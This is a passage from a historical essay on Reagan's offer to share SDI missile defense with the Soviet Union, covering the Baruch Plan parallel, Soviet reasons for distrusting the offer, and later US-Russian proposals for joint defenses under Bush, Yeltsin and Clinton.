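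### The Baruch Plan

Reagan believed that the United States had once made a similar offer. He mentioned it to Gorbachev at Geneva and again on the Saturday afternoon at Reykjavik, after Gorbachev warned that he would end the negotiation if he felt the Americans were trying to outsmart him. Reagan said this would not happen. According to the State Department, he then recalled that after the war only the Americans had nuclear weapons, and that they had offered to turn them over to international control. They "could have dictated to the whole world", he said, but had not. Gorbachev went on to his next question, about medium-range missiles.

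Reagan was referring to the Baruch Plan. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on a new United Nations commission for atomic energy, presented it in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of all atomic work and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to prevent the punishment. The United States would reveal what it knew in stages, and once the controls were working it would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

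The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto and feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. The talks failed, and in 1949 the Soviets tested their own bomb.

After hearing Reagan's thinking about an international shield, Adelman had some of his agency's experts take what Carlucci called a "quick look". Their terms of reference, which Carlucci attached to his memorandum, describe the idea as analogous to the Baruch Plan. In both cases, one international body would control a technology that the United States led in and that could threaten everyone else. The experts were to review the history of the Baruch Plan, ask whether a similar arrangement was feasible in 1987, and consider how the Soviets, the allies and Congress would react.

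They were also to consider how the shield would affect American security if the Soviets joined it without changing their political system or their aims in the world. They were to take into account that since 1946 nuclear technology had spread, serious threats had emerged from countries other than the Soviet Union, and the United States had lost influence in international organizations.

In 1946 the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations, and the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. Nitze's and Adelman's comments suggest that by 1987 the Americans had the same worry. Each side might have seen a body that the other trusted to run the shield as being under the other's control.

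The two offers also had similar timing. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have accepted controls and inspection while the Americans still had their bombs. Under the July letter, they would have had to give up their ballistic missiles to get a share of the defense. Both offers would have let the United States keep its technological advantage until late in the process, and the Soviets would have had to trust it until then. The international shield of February 1987 was better in this respect because the agreement on defense was to come first.

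Reagan saw the history of 1946 as evidence of American good faith, but it could also serve as a warning. The United States had made an offer it considered generous, and the Soviets had refused it for reasons that applied again in 1987. The newer offer was also harder to assess. The bombs already existed when Baruch made his proposal, and he could say in some detail what the United States would hand over and when, whereas nobody in 1987 could say what the shield would consist of.

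Adelman's experts had until 18 February 1987 to produce a first draft. Reagan saw Carlucci's memorandum the same day and approved its recommendation to coordinate this work with Thresher Rain. Nobody seems to have published the experts' conclusions. Their instructions do not suggest much enthusiasm for the idea. They were to finish by summarizing its long-term "issues and problems", and Adelman had already told the president about several problems he saw himself.

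### Sharing without the technology

Near the end of the meeting on 10 February, Shultz avoided the difficulty by reminding the group that the United States was offering "to share the benefits of SDI, not the technology". According to the Office of the Historian, he said that eliminating ballistic missiles had been a clear way for all the world to share its benefits.

On this reading, the United States could share the benefits of SDI without giving anyone any part of it or showing the Soviets its software or satellites. If the Soviets scrapped their ballistic missiles, no ballistic missiles would be aimed at them. This reading avoided most of the conflicts among the criteria and fitted the wording of the July letter.

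It did not fit much of what Reagan had said. His guidance of June 1986 had promised to share the defense itself, eventually with "all responsible nations of the world", according to the State Department. At a meeting in February 1987, Reagan and Secretary of State Shultz were still describing two different offers, and nobody pointed out the difference. Reagan wanted the world to have a working shield, while Shultz wanted the prospect of a shield to bring about disarmament.

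Shultz's version depended on eliminating ballistic missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been examining what that would take. After Reykjavik, Reagan had told them to plan for eliminating the missiles by 1996 without increasing the risk or the defense budget. Carlucci told Reagan in an April 1987 memorandum, *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*, that the Chiefs could hold either the risk or the cost constant, but not both.

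The Chiefs thought the Soviets would probably make up for their lost missiles with other weapons. By 1996 the Soviets might have about 450 bombers carrying 5,400 cruise missiles and bombs, and up to 2,000 more cruise missiles on submarines. The United States had few defenses against aircraft, because it had made little sense to build them while missiles could get through anyway. It would need air defenses, more bombers and probably stronger conventional forces. The Chiefs estimated that this would cost about $390 billion more than their budget.

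Weinberger called the cost "really quite unachievable", though he still thought a world without ballistic missiles was a worthwhile goal over a much longer period. He also said that the United States would need SDI before 1996 to protect against Soviet cheating, and that the Reykjavik terms did not allow enough of it by then. He had made the elimination of missiles a condition of sharing, and he was now telling the White House that the United States could not afford to meet that condition on the schedule it had proposed.

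The CIA doubted the plan for another reason. According to Wilson, Robert Gates, the agency's acting director, wrote in January 1987 that the Soviets were very unlikely to agree to eliminate ballistic missiles. He thought that if they did, they would be better placed to exploit the new situation than most people realized.

### How the studies ended

Officials first stopped work on eliminating missiles. In his April memorandum, Carlucci noted that the Soviets had shown no interest, and he recommended no further analysis of the Reykjavik formula unless the Soviets moved toward it. The July letter had tied sharing to elimination, so there was little reason to hurry with a plan for sharing. The international shield did not depend on elimination in the same way, so the recommendation did not formally rule it out.

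It seems to have faded all the same. When the planning group met again to discuss SDI on 11 March 1987, it spent its time on how to stop Congress from cutting the program's money or imposing the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. According to the minutes from the Office of the Historian, nobody mentioned the international shield, Thresher Rain or the comparison with 1946. Cooperation came up once, at the very end, after Adelman pointed out that the Soviets had a missile defense around Moscow. "Maybe we can cooperate," Reagan said, and suggested moving the Soviet system to Minnesota, adding that he "didn't carry that state anyway". (Minnesota was Mondale's home state, and the only one Reagan had lost in 1984.)

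The Iran-Contra affair may have played a part. The scandal brought Reagan to the lowest point of his presidency in the first half of 1987. Wilson wonders whether it made it harder for him to overcome the skepticism of the Joint Chiefs and the CIA, but says he does not know. It is also unclear whether the scandal hurt the prospects for sharing, which had even fewer supporters in the government.

Thresher Rain's second phase may have produced a report or simply stopped. The most likely place to find out is the papers of William Tobey, who worked on SDI for the National Security Council staff. The Reagan Library's inventory *Tobey, William H.: Files, 1987-1988*, last changed in August 2024, lists 14 Thresher Rain folders and a document titled "Sharing Options", dated 23 December 1986. All of them were closed to researchers, as were three folders titled "Sharing II", although the State Department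 has since published Poindexter's memorandum on Keyworth's plan from one of these three.

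## Why the Soviet leadership did not believe the offer

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union milk factories. Soviet officials had other reasons, some of which would have applied even if they had trusted Reagan completely.

Much of the evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former missile engineer on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee who helped coordinate Soviet arms control policy. *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, by the historian David Holloway, reproduces four of them. The longest is a question-and-answer briefing that the Foreign Ministry or another agency prepared for the meeting with Reagan. It is a better guide to the bureaucracy's views than to Gorbachev's, because days before the summit he rejected his officials' draft position in favor of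 bolder proposals from his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the same collection to reconstruct the Soviet response to SDI.

### Export controls

Western governments had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc since the late 1940s. They coordinated the limits through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris to which Japan and most NATO members belonged. CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and a member normally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union. The lists included computers and lasers, both of which a missile defense would have needed.

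In December 1981, after the Polish government declared martial law, Reagan suspended licenses for selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under license. West European governments told their companies to honor their contracts, and Reagan lifted these sanctions in November.

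The gas pipeline was a closer parallel to missile defense than milk factories were. Washington tried to stop deliveries for the pipeline because of events in Poland, even though companies had already signed contracts.

Gorbachev's examples were out of date by October 1986. That June, Franklin Vargo, a Commerce Department official, described American trade policy in draft testimony for Congress, a copy of which is in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron June 1986 (6)* (1986). In January the department had stopped presuming it would refuse licenses for technical data on finding and producing oil and gas, and had begun deciding case by case. It generally approved the equipment itself unless CoCom had to review the sale. Soviet orders for American machinery had risen from about $70 million in 1984 to $240 million in 1985. Milk factories were an especially poor example because the department had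 chosen food processing as its main industry for promoting sales. More than 40 American companies planned to show their products at a Moscow food industry fair in September, a month before the summit.

But Gorbachev was right about strategic technology. Vargo wrote that strategic goods and technology were "not areas where we are or will be interested in trade expansion", and Soviet officials knew they lacked them. In the briefing for Reykjavik, they estimated that Soviet research on space-based defenses was four to five years behind. They blamed this partly on inferior optical electronics, laser gyroscopes, cooling systems and small, fast computers. A shield would have needed good versions of all of these. Poindexter's criterion on technology transfer suggests that Gorbachev understood the American position fairly well.

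Vargo reported that Soviet trade officials also complained to American companies that they could not rely on them as suppliers, because the American government could force the companies to cancel contracts. Congress had recently changed the law so that the president could no longer do this for reasons of foreign policy, unless he certified that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to American strategic interests. The change gave more security to a buyer of tractors, but it would have helped much less with a missile shield, which the Soviet Union would have needed most in the kind of crisis that the exception covered.

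### Later presidents and the ABM Treaty

At Geneva, Gorbachev had asked why he should believe a promise that other people would have to keep. Reagan eventually answered by proposing a treaty in July 1986. By then, however, Soviet leaders had seen his administration reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon had signed in 1972.

American governments had applied the ban on space-based defenses in Article V of the ABM Treaty to every kind of technology. On 6 October 1985, six weeks before the Geneva summit, McFarlane said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had argued that Article V covered only interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, because the treaty defined a missile defense as a system "currently consisting of" them. He read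 the agreed statement on new technology as requiring the two sides to talk before deploying it, but not forbidding either to test it.

Allied governments and members of Congress protested. About a week later Shultz announced that the broad reading was fully justified but that SDI would follow the narrow one. This calmed the allies, but it made the limits on SDI a matter of American policy, which Washington could change without asking Moscow.

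A treaty on sharing would have been even easier to reinterpret than the ABM Treaty, which named the things it banned. In the July letter, Reagan promised to share "the benefits" of a defense that did not exist. A later administration could have argued that the benefits were the cuts in missiles and that it owed the Soviet Union nothing else. Shultz was already close to this view in February 1987, while Reagan was still in office.

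The older agreements on offensive weapons were in trouble too. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. According to Podvig, the American debate in 1985 about whether to keep observing it added to an impression in Moscow that the whole system of arms control treaties was falling apart. At the end of May 1986, two months before he offered Gorbachev a new treaty, Reagan announced that the United States might stop complying with SALT II.

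Soviet officials responded by asking for lasting restrictions. In the briefing, they set ten years as the shortest acceptable promise not to leave the ABM Treaty. Such a promise would have run until 1996, well after Reagan left office. They thought it especially important to confine work on space-based defenses to laboratories. The Pentagon opposed defining the limits this precisely. A text signed "Cap", which the State Department printed with an October 1986 memorandum from Ikle to Weinberger, called for rejecting any option that defined "what it is we can and cannot do" in SDI research.

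Like the offer to share, a promise to stay in the ABM Treaty depended on later presidents keeping it. But the Soviets expected to detect a breach of the treaty early, and they could not have done the same with a broken promise to share. They thought the United States would need hundreds of armed satellites, which it would test in space and then launch in stages, and they had built a tracking system that would observe them.

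### A promise with no immediate cost

The United States gave up nothing when Reagan made the offer. This is an obvious reason to discount it, but it appears in neither the briefing nor the Politburo's discussion after Reykjavik, so its influence in Moscow can only be inferred. Gorbachev had expressed a related worry in 1985, shortly after taking office. According to Hunt and Reynolds's *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, he warned Reagan that trust would not grow if one talked "as if in two languages", one for private contacts and another for the audience.

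The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. According to the briefing that Holloway published, Soviet scientists had carried out five underground tests since 1980 to study nuclear-driven X-ray lasers and had postponed three more because of the moratorium. The Americans had carried out ten such tests and continued testing during the moratorium. Soviet officials concluded that the United States had refused to join the moratorium mainly because it wanted to finish designing these weapons.

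Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete, so continued American nuclear testing looked to Moscow like evidence that he, or at least his government, was planning something else. Proposing a halt to testing also gave the Soviets a way to judge American intentions. Chernyaev advised Gorbachev before the summit that "if there are no tests, there will be no SDI". He exaggerated, because most SDI research was not on nuclear weapons, but a halt would have required an immediate sacrifice from the United States.

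The Soviet moratorium was only a partial sacrifice. The same officials discussed resuming tests at a faster pace for a year or two to catch up, and how to soften the international reaction if they did. Even so, the moratorium had delayed weapons the Soviet Union wanted, while the offer to share had not delayed anything in the American program.

### Why two shields seemed worse than none

One question in the briefing is why the Soviet Union was refusing to create a strategic defense with the United States. The answer does not discuss whether the Americans would keep a promise to share.

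The officials first considered what would happen if only one side had a defense, and quoted Reagan's admission of the danger in his March 1983 speech. They then considered both sides having offensive and defensive systems, and decided that "the situation becomes worse than when they have only offensive systems". They wrote that, by their calculations, even "insignificant, minor advantages" in one side's defense would immediately destabilize the balance, and that cutting offensive weapons would not fix this. Computer control of the systems might also create dangerous situations, and they believed the United States was clearly set on having the better defense.

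The briefing does not include the calculations, but the example of A and B suggests when the claim is true. If each country's shield stops 400 warheads, making A's 10 percent better reduces the number that land on A in retaliation only from 460 to 420. If each shield stops 2,500, the same improvement reduces the number from 250 to zero. A small advantage would therefore have mattered far more with the nearly perfect shields that Reagan wanted than with modest ones.

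Reagan offered to prevent a monopoly on missile defense, but Soviet officials also feared having a weaker defense than the United States. This made sharing much harder, because the Soviet Union would have needed a defense that matched the American one and kept matching it as American engineers improved theirs.

Soviet leaders had reason to doubt the offer because their factories could not have turned American designs into a matching shield. One briefing lists Soviet weaknesses in manufacturing, including very pure materials for sensors and circuits, finely polished optics, and the deep-cooled detectors that pick up heat at long wavelengths. The United States could have supplied finished components instead, but the Soviet Union would then have relied on its rival for repairs and replacements.

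Gorbachev's military advisers also thought that any space system carrying weapons was both offensive and defensive, and that SDI could strike objects in space, on the earth and in the air. They were confident that they could detect nuclear weapons aboard a satellite but thought it "extremely difficult" to detect other weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years, told his colleagues on 14 October, after the summit, that people called SDI a shield but that "its purpose is completely different".

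The Soviets may have suspected that the Americans wanted weapons in space that could strike the earth partly because they were studying such weapons themselves. Podvig found that a Soviet program approved in July 1985 included studies of weapons that would attack targets on earth from space. Reagan's offer would have eased that fear only if sharing had included enough access to the American satellites to show what they could hit, and American officials were reluctant to give that access.

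### Cheaper ways to beat a shield

Gorbachev told Reagan at Geneva about a simpler answer to SDI, but his government was funding research similar to SDI itself. In July 1985 it had approved two large research programs meant to create, by 1995, the technical basis for a layered defense on the ground and in space, in case the country needed one. Much of the work was older, and design bureaus used SDI to win support for projects they already had, according to Podvig.

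The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'* reported that Soviet officials denied at a December 1985 news conference that their country planned any "Star Wars" research. Two days earlier, Soviet military writers had suggested cheaper responses, including mines in orbit, coatings to deflect lasers, and more missiles with greater accuracy.

Soviet scientists had already advised that there was no hurry. A commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of lasers and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The officials who prepared the Reykjavik briefing did not expect full deployment of space-based defenses until after 2010. They estimated that a multilayered American shield could in theory be about 99 percent effective by 2010 to 2020, but added that nobody could judge its real prospects without considering possible countermeasures.

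The Soviet Union began a coordinated effort on countermeasures only after Reykjavik. On 14 October 1986 the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry for proposals to speed up this work, and in 1987 the government approved two programs, one to help missiles get through a defense and the other to attack the defense's satellites. Podvig describes most of the projects as relatively inexpensive and feasible with existing technology.

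| Countermeasure | How it would work | How far it got by 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines that burn for a shorter time | Give the defense less time to hit a missile while it climbs | Research |
| Rotating missiles and heat-absorbing material | Keep a laser from heating one spot for long enough | Research |
| Missiles with five to ten second stages | Turn one target into several early in the flight | Detailed study |
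| Gliding warheads | Travel mostly inside the atmosphere to avoid detection and interception | Two test flights in 1990 |
| Interceptors launched from the ground at satellites | Destroy the weapons and sensors in orbit | One system in service in April 1991, another tested in 1990 |

The Soviets never deployed their measures for getting missiles through a defense. They had designed these measures in case the talks on cutting missiles failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and neither happened. Podvig thinks the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to keep negotiating cuts. But that was in 1987, after Gorbachev had dismissed the offer twice. In 1985 and 1986 he had his scientists' general advice and a defense industry that wanted to build a shield.

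If cheap countermeasures could defeat the American defense, the United States could presumably have used similar ones against a Soviet copy, so a shared system would have been of little value to Moscow. Its designs might have helped Soviet engineers defeat the American version, as American officials feared, but there is no sign in the Soviet papers that anyone in Moscow saw this as a reason to accept the offer.

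Podvig argues that the Soviet political leadership wanted to restrict missile defense partly because it could not resist pressure from its own defense industry to match the Americans. Limits on SDI would have given Gorbachev an argument against that industry, but a promise to share SDI in the next century would not have stopped the industry's demands for money in the meantime.

### Reagan's sincerity and his power

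Gorbachev described Reagan differently to different audiences. He told the Politburo on 14 October that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook" and that the meeting had revealed the American representatives as "people without conscience", whose methods were pressure and deceit. But he needed his colleagues' support for the large concessions he had offered, and a harsh account of the Americans helped protect him from looking naive. On the flight home two days earlier, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, he had told his staff that the summit had made him more of an optimist. He said he understood Reagan's domestic problems and that the president had not been completely free in his decisions.

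Gorbachev told the Politburo that whenever the talks reached a big issue, Reagan referred to the need to consult his experts, and that the experts he had brought came mainly from "right reactionary forces". According to Hunt and Reynolds, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had told him before Geneva that Reagan wanted to be remembered as a great peacemaker. Gorbachev could believe that Reagan sincerely meant to share missile defense and still expect Weinberger, Congress or the next president to prevent it.

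Gorbachev's remarks about milk factories and a second American revolution fit this reading well. But he plainly distrusted the administration as a whole, and the records do not show him considering how much of that distrust applied to Reagan personally.

The clearest statement of the difference is in a top secret memorandum to Gorbachev dated 26 June 1986 and headed as coming from Chernyaev. It was almost certainly written by Jack Matlock, the senior Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff. The Reagan Library lists it among Matlock's papers as a memorandum from Chernyaev, but it is in English, and Matlock's file for that month holds three copies. It also contains jokes that no aide would have sent the general secretary, such as that a colleague is in hospital with a broken jaw after an argument about SDI and that readers of *Pravda* use the newspaper as toilet paper. No paper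 in the folder names the author, so Matlock's authorship is an inference.

The imaginary Chernyaev tells Gorbachev that Reagan may be sincere, "but this is irrelevant", because he "won't be President when the question arises". He argues that even if a treaty obliged the United States to share, Soviet technicians could not make the system work, and Moscow would depend on the Americans for spare parts. He advises Gorbachev to settle for an extension of the ABM Treaty until Reagan has left office, to give the Soviets time to find out whether SDI is a real threat.

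The memorandum is good evidence of what an American official could work out for himself, but historians should not use it as evidence of what Chernyaev thought. A month before Reagan sent the July letter, a member of his staff had apparently explained why a treaty would not be enough. He had also guessed the Soviet strategy quite accurately, since the genuine briefing that autumn gave delay as a main purpose of keeping the ABM Treaty.

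### Whether Gorbachev missed an opening

Some Americans have thought that Gorbachev threw away a historic chance. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, SDI's first chief scientist says the failure at Reykjavik haunted him for decades, and he traces it to the four words of the title. He complains more about the laboratory limit than about sharing, but the same criticism could apply to both, since Gorbachev refused to explore what Reagan was offering.

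Many of Reagan's own officials did not believe in his offer. Gorbachev should have understood that position, because he had been in it himself. The officials who drafted his January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons thought there was almost no chance that the Americans would accept it, and valued it for negotiation and propaganda. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev took the plan seriously and used it to commit his own military to deep cuts. That April he complained to visiting American congressmen that people called his proposals propaganda, and suggested that they "catch Gorbachev at his word" and test his intentions by accepting. He did not test Reagan's offer in the same way.

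Some evidence suggests that the Soviet leadership also had tactical reasons to reject the offer. Hunt and Reynolds describe a Soviet "star peace" campaign before Geneva that presented SDI as the only obstacle to nuclear arms control. At the Politburo on 14 October, Gorbachev reminded his colleagues that they had planned either to reach an agreement at Reykjavik or to use the summit "for unmasking American positions". The briefing is stronger evidence. Its drafters wanted to keep the ABM Treaty to delay the American defense, "gain time to conduct analogous work in our own country", and develop countermeasures. Ikle had told Weinberger in June that Moscow was doing this, and he was at least partly right.

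In public, Soviet officials took a gentler line. According to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, Gorbachev and his chief arms negotiator, Viktor Karpov, said after the summit that they had not asked the United States to give up SDI, only to keep it to research within the ABM Treaty for ten years. This was accurate, but it left out the leadership's hope that keeping SDI in the laboratory for ten years would let Soviet engineers catch up.

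But using SDI for bargaining is different from pretending to disbelieve the offer to share it. If they had been pretending, somebody might have discussed privately what a shared defense could be worth, or how to get better terms. The Politburo members had received the records of the Reykjavik conversations the day before they met, so they could read Reagan's offer. Nobody mentions it in the notes of their long discussion, even to ridicule it. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in Washington for 24 years and knew the Americans better than anyone else present, spoke only about television coverage and the reaction of NATO allies.

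Podvig also doubts that limiting SDI was the main Soviet goal. He found no sign that Moscow considered trading its strategic missiles for limits on the American program, and he thinks it wanted the limits so that it could reduce those missiles safely. After Reykjavik, Moscow began to follow the limits it was demanding of the United States. In February 1987 officials canceled the experiments on a Soviet spacecraft, Skif-DM, that might have looked like tests of a space weapon. They launched the craft in May, but it failed to reach orbit. A government that only wanted time to build its own shield would have had less reason to cancel the experiments.

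Gorbachev may well have underestimated how sincere Reagan's offer was, but it is much less likely that this prevented an agreement. His officials thought that two shields would be more dangerous than none, so they might still have rejected the offer even if Reagan had convinced them that he would share SDI.

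## Offers to cooperate on missile defense after Reykjavik

When Reagan went to Moscow at the end of May 1988, relations were far better than at Reykjavik. He and Gorbachev had signed a treaty in December 1987 to scrap their ground-launched medium-range missiles, and Gorbachev began the first full meeting by assuring him that the Muscovites' welcome was sincere. If the Soviets had refused Reagan's offer to share missile defense mainly out of hostility, their answer should have softened as relations improved.

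According to the State Department, Reagan first asked for a written right to deploy missile defenses after an agreed period of staying in the ABM Treaty. Later in the same meeting, he said that the United States would make a working system available to all countries and would not deploy it until nuclear weapons were gone. He did not ask to put either promise in the agreement, so the text he wanted Gorbachev to accept would have allowed the United States to deploy defenses while nuclear weapons still existed.

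Reagan then reminded Gorbachev of the offer he had made at Geneva. Gorbachev said he doubted it, because the United States had refused to work out inspections of the cruise missiles aboard its warships and no one could believe that it would open its laboratories. This was a better argument than the one about milk factories, because it was about military secrecy and the refusal was recent.

Carlucci, by then Secretary of Defense, objected that verifying a deployed weapon was different from exchanging data and observing research. He was right about laboratory visits, but in 1987 he had told Reagan that the Soviets would probably need access to a shared shield's programming, which is much closer to inspecting a warship.

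Gorbachev wanted protection that did not depend on American goodwill. He proposed that if either country breached the ABM Treaty, the other would be released from its promise to halve its strategic arms. Shultz and Carlucci objected. Shultz said the two sides still disagreed about what the treaty allowed, and that the United States already considered a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to be a violation. The formula would not have settled such disputes, but it would have let the Soviet Union respond to an American breach by keeping the missiles it had not yet cut.

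### A smaller shield

The Soviets eventually stopped insisting on that link. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) dates the change to September 1987, but Gorbachev was still asking for the link in 1988. *A Russian Reversal on SDI* (Lepingwell, 1992) puts the decisive concession in September 1989, which fits the American record better. When the Soviets signed the START I strategic arms treaty in 1991, they stated unilaterally that the treaty could work only if both sides kept to the ABM Treaty.

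In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush's administration narrowed SDI's goal to stopping a limited attack, such as an accidental or unauthorized launch, and called the new system Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS). That August a failed coup against Gorbachev left it unclear for several days who controlled the Soviet nuclear forces. In September Bush asked the Soviet Union to join him in permitting limited defenses.

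According to Podvig, Soviet leaders had always rejected such proposals because they thought any limited defense would expand and American offers to cooperate were not serious. On 5 October 1991, Gorbachev agreed to discuss such a proposal and suggested studying a joint early warning system.

There are plausible reasons why Gorbachev changed his mind, although Podvig says he did so "for no apparent reason". A shield against a few missiles would have threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate much less than the one Reagan wanted, and the coup had made an unauthorized Soviet launch easier to imagine. Gorbachev was also losing power to Boris Yeltsin and needed Western help. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December, before anyone could find out what he would have accepted.

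### Yeltsin's global shield

Russian President Boris Yeltsin went much further on 31 January 1992, when he told the United Nations Security Council that Russia was ready to build and jointly operate a global defense in place of SDI. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Calls for Worldwide Antimissile Defense System* described this as "more an idea than a concrete plan". Yeltsin's proposal resembled the international shield that Reagan had suggested to his advisers in 1987.

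Yeltsin met Bush at Camp David the next day and proposed joint manufacturing, which he called "a measure of trust between us". He said the project could employ some of Russia's 2,000 nuclear weapons experts (White House, *Memorandum of Conversation between President Bush and President Yeltsin*, 1992). At the news conference afterward, Yeltsin said the two countries no longer considered each other potential enemies. Bush said they had talked about the shield but had "reached no decision" (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia*, 1992).

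Hostility had ended, at least between the presidents, and Russia's leader wanted a joint missile shield. That summer Lepingwell, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, examined Russia's motives and thought they were more economic than military. The 1992 budget had cut weapons purchases by about 80 percent, and Russian missile builders wanted American contracts. Russian scientists, whom CoCom's export controls had shut out, also hoped to work directly on the most sensitive Western technology.

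The American SDI office was interested in a smaller arrangement, spending up to $50 million on Russian technologies and devices, which would have brought technology to the United States without sending any back. Even buying Soviet technology was difficult. In late 1990 the Pentagon arranged to buy a Soviet nuclear reactor designed for spacecraft, which caused a furor in the Soviet Union when newspapers reported that it was for SDI. The American government had still not approved the import when Lepingwell wrote.

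American officials had good reasons to hold back technology even from a friendly Russia. It might reach other countries, and Russian democracy might not last. Yeltsin had warned Bush at Camp David that if his reforms failed, Russia would become a police state and the arms race would start again. The Americans now had to worry about Yeltsin's successors, much as Gorbachev had asked at Geneva why he should believe an American promise that later presidents would have to keep.

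Russian officers were also doubtful. The military press was overwhelmingly hostile to a joint defense, and one article predicted that the United States could neutralize all foreign nuclear missiles between 2000 and 2005. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the former Soviet strategic forces, supported a joint defense but thought deployment might not begin for five or ten years. "They hide things and we hide things," he explained.

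### The Global Protection System

In a joint statement on 17 June 1992, Bush and Yeltsin agreed to work with allies and other interested states to develop the concept of a system against limited missile attacks (*Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992). Neither country promised to share anything in particular, but a high-level group would explore a center for sharing early warning information, cooperation on defense technology, and the legal changes that a joint system would need.

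Dennis Ross led the American side of the group, and Yuri Mamedov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Russian side. By November three teams of experts were at work, according to *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev 1992). Alexander Savelyev, a Russian analyst, favored a joint defense and wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty to make room for it, but his government did not want to abandon the treaty. Grigory Berdennikov, a senior foreign ministry official, argued that the treaty restricted only national defenses, so the two countries could build a jointly controlled one without changing the treaty.

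Berdennikov's reading was convenient for Russia because it would have kept the ban on an American shield unless Russia helped to run it. According to Savelyev, the two governments would have jointly controlled research, development, deployment and operation, and neither could have built a separate strategic defense beyond the one site that the treaty allowed.

In September the Americans proposed nearly the opposite, removing most of the treaty's limits and letting both sides put defenses in space after ten years. According to Podvig, the proposal did not mention cooperative measures. He found no record of a Russian reply but assumes that Moscow did not like it. Under the American plan Russia would have given up the treaty and got no share in return, which is roughly what Gorbachev had accused Reagan in 1986 of wanting.

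The talks ended when Bill Clinton became president in January 1993. Strobe Talbott, who became Clinton's deputy secretary of state, recalls that Clinton had no enthusiasm for strategic defense. In *Unfinished Business*, a memoir excerpt from the Arms Control Association, he writes that the Russians were happy to drop the subject because they had seen the talks largely as a favor to Bush, who needed to placate Republican supporters of SDI. Podvig describes more genuine Russian enthusiasm, especially in the defense industry. Talbott worked closely with Mamedov and probably reports the diplomats' view accurately, but the missile builders may well have believed in the project.

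Clinton's government also ended SDI. On 13 May 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the end of the "Star Wars" era (Lang 2018, *SMDC History*). He renamed the SDI organization and gave priority to defenses against shorter-range missiles. That July the GAO (1993), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the United States had spent more than $30 billion on the program. The United States had not deployed a shield, so no president ever had to decide whether to keep Reagan's promise to share it.

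### Clinton's hundred interceptors

Clinton returned to the subject after North Korea tested a multistage rocket in 1998. His officials planned a defense of all fifty states against small attacks, beginning with 100 interceptors in Alaska. Because the ABM Treaty prohibited this, they spent nearly a year trying to persuade Russia to amend the treaty. According to Talbott, they were willing to share early warning data and new interceptor technologies in return.

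The Americans thought Russia should be reassured because it would keep more than 1,000 warheads, enough to easily overwhelm 100 interceptors. But Russian generals made the same calculation as country B's planners in the example. They assumed that the United States could destroy 90 percent of their force in a first strike, leaving about 100 warheads, perhaps few enough for the defense to stop.

The example also shows what real sharing might have achieved. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a shield that can stop 100. An American first strike would destroy 81 percent of Russia's force, leaving 190 warheads, and 90 of them would land on the United States. With no shields, 100 would land. A matching Russian shield would therefore have restored most of the retaliation that the American one took away. But the Americans were offering only technologies, so Russia would have had to pay for its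 own shield when it could barely maintain its warning satellites.

The Russians worried even more about the radars, satellites and command network behind the interceptors, because once those existed, they said, the United States could quickly add more interceptors. They had also seen the United States change its position on the ABM Treaty again. A 1993 Pentagon review had found that testing a new defense against shorter-range missiles would violate the treaty as officials then understood it. In January 1995, while the two countries were still negotiating about such systems, the United States declared on its own that the same defense complied.

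Vladimir Putin, Russia's new president, refused Clinton's offer in Moscow in June 2000. He said he knew that the United States was not preparing a nuclear attack on his country, but that they had to treat the balance carefully, with an eye to the future. He warned that Russia's response would probably be "asymmetrical", the word Gorbachev had used at Reykjavik. Putin was not always candid, and Talbott thought that he simply hoped for better terms from the next president. Still, his argument assumed only that the United States might become an enemy after it had built the shield.

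The approaching election weakened the offer. Clinton's officials warned that his successor might build a larger defense and leave the treaty. The Russians thought that Al Gore would give them a deal or a delay anyway, and that George W. Bush would not feel bound by anything Clinton had signed. After two failed tests, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, and Bush took the United States out of the treaty.

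### A warning center in a schoolhouse

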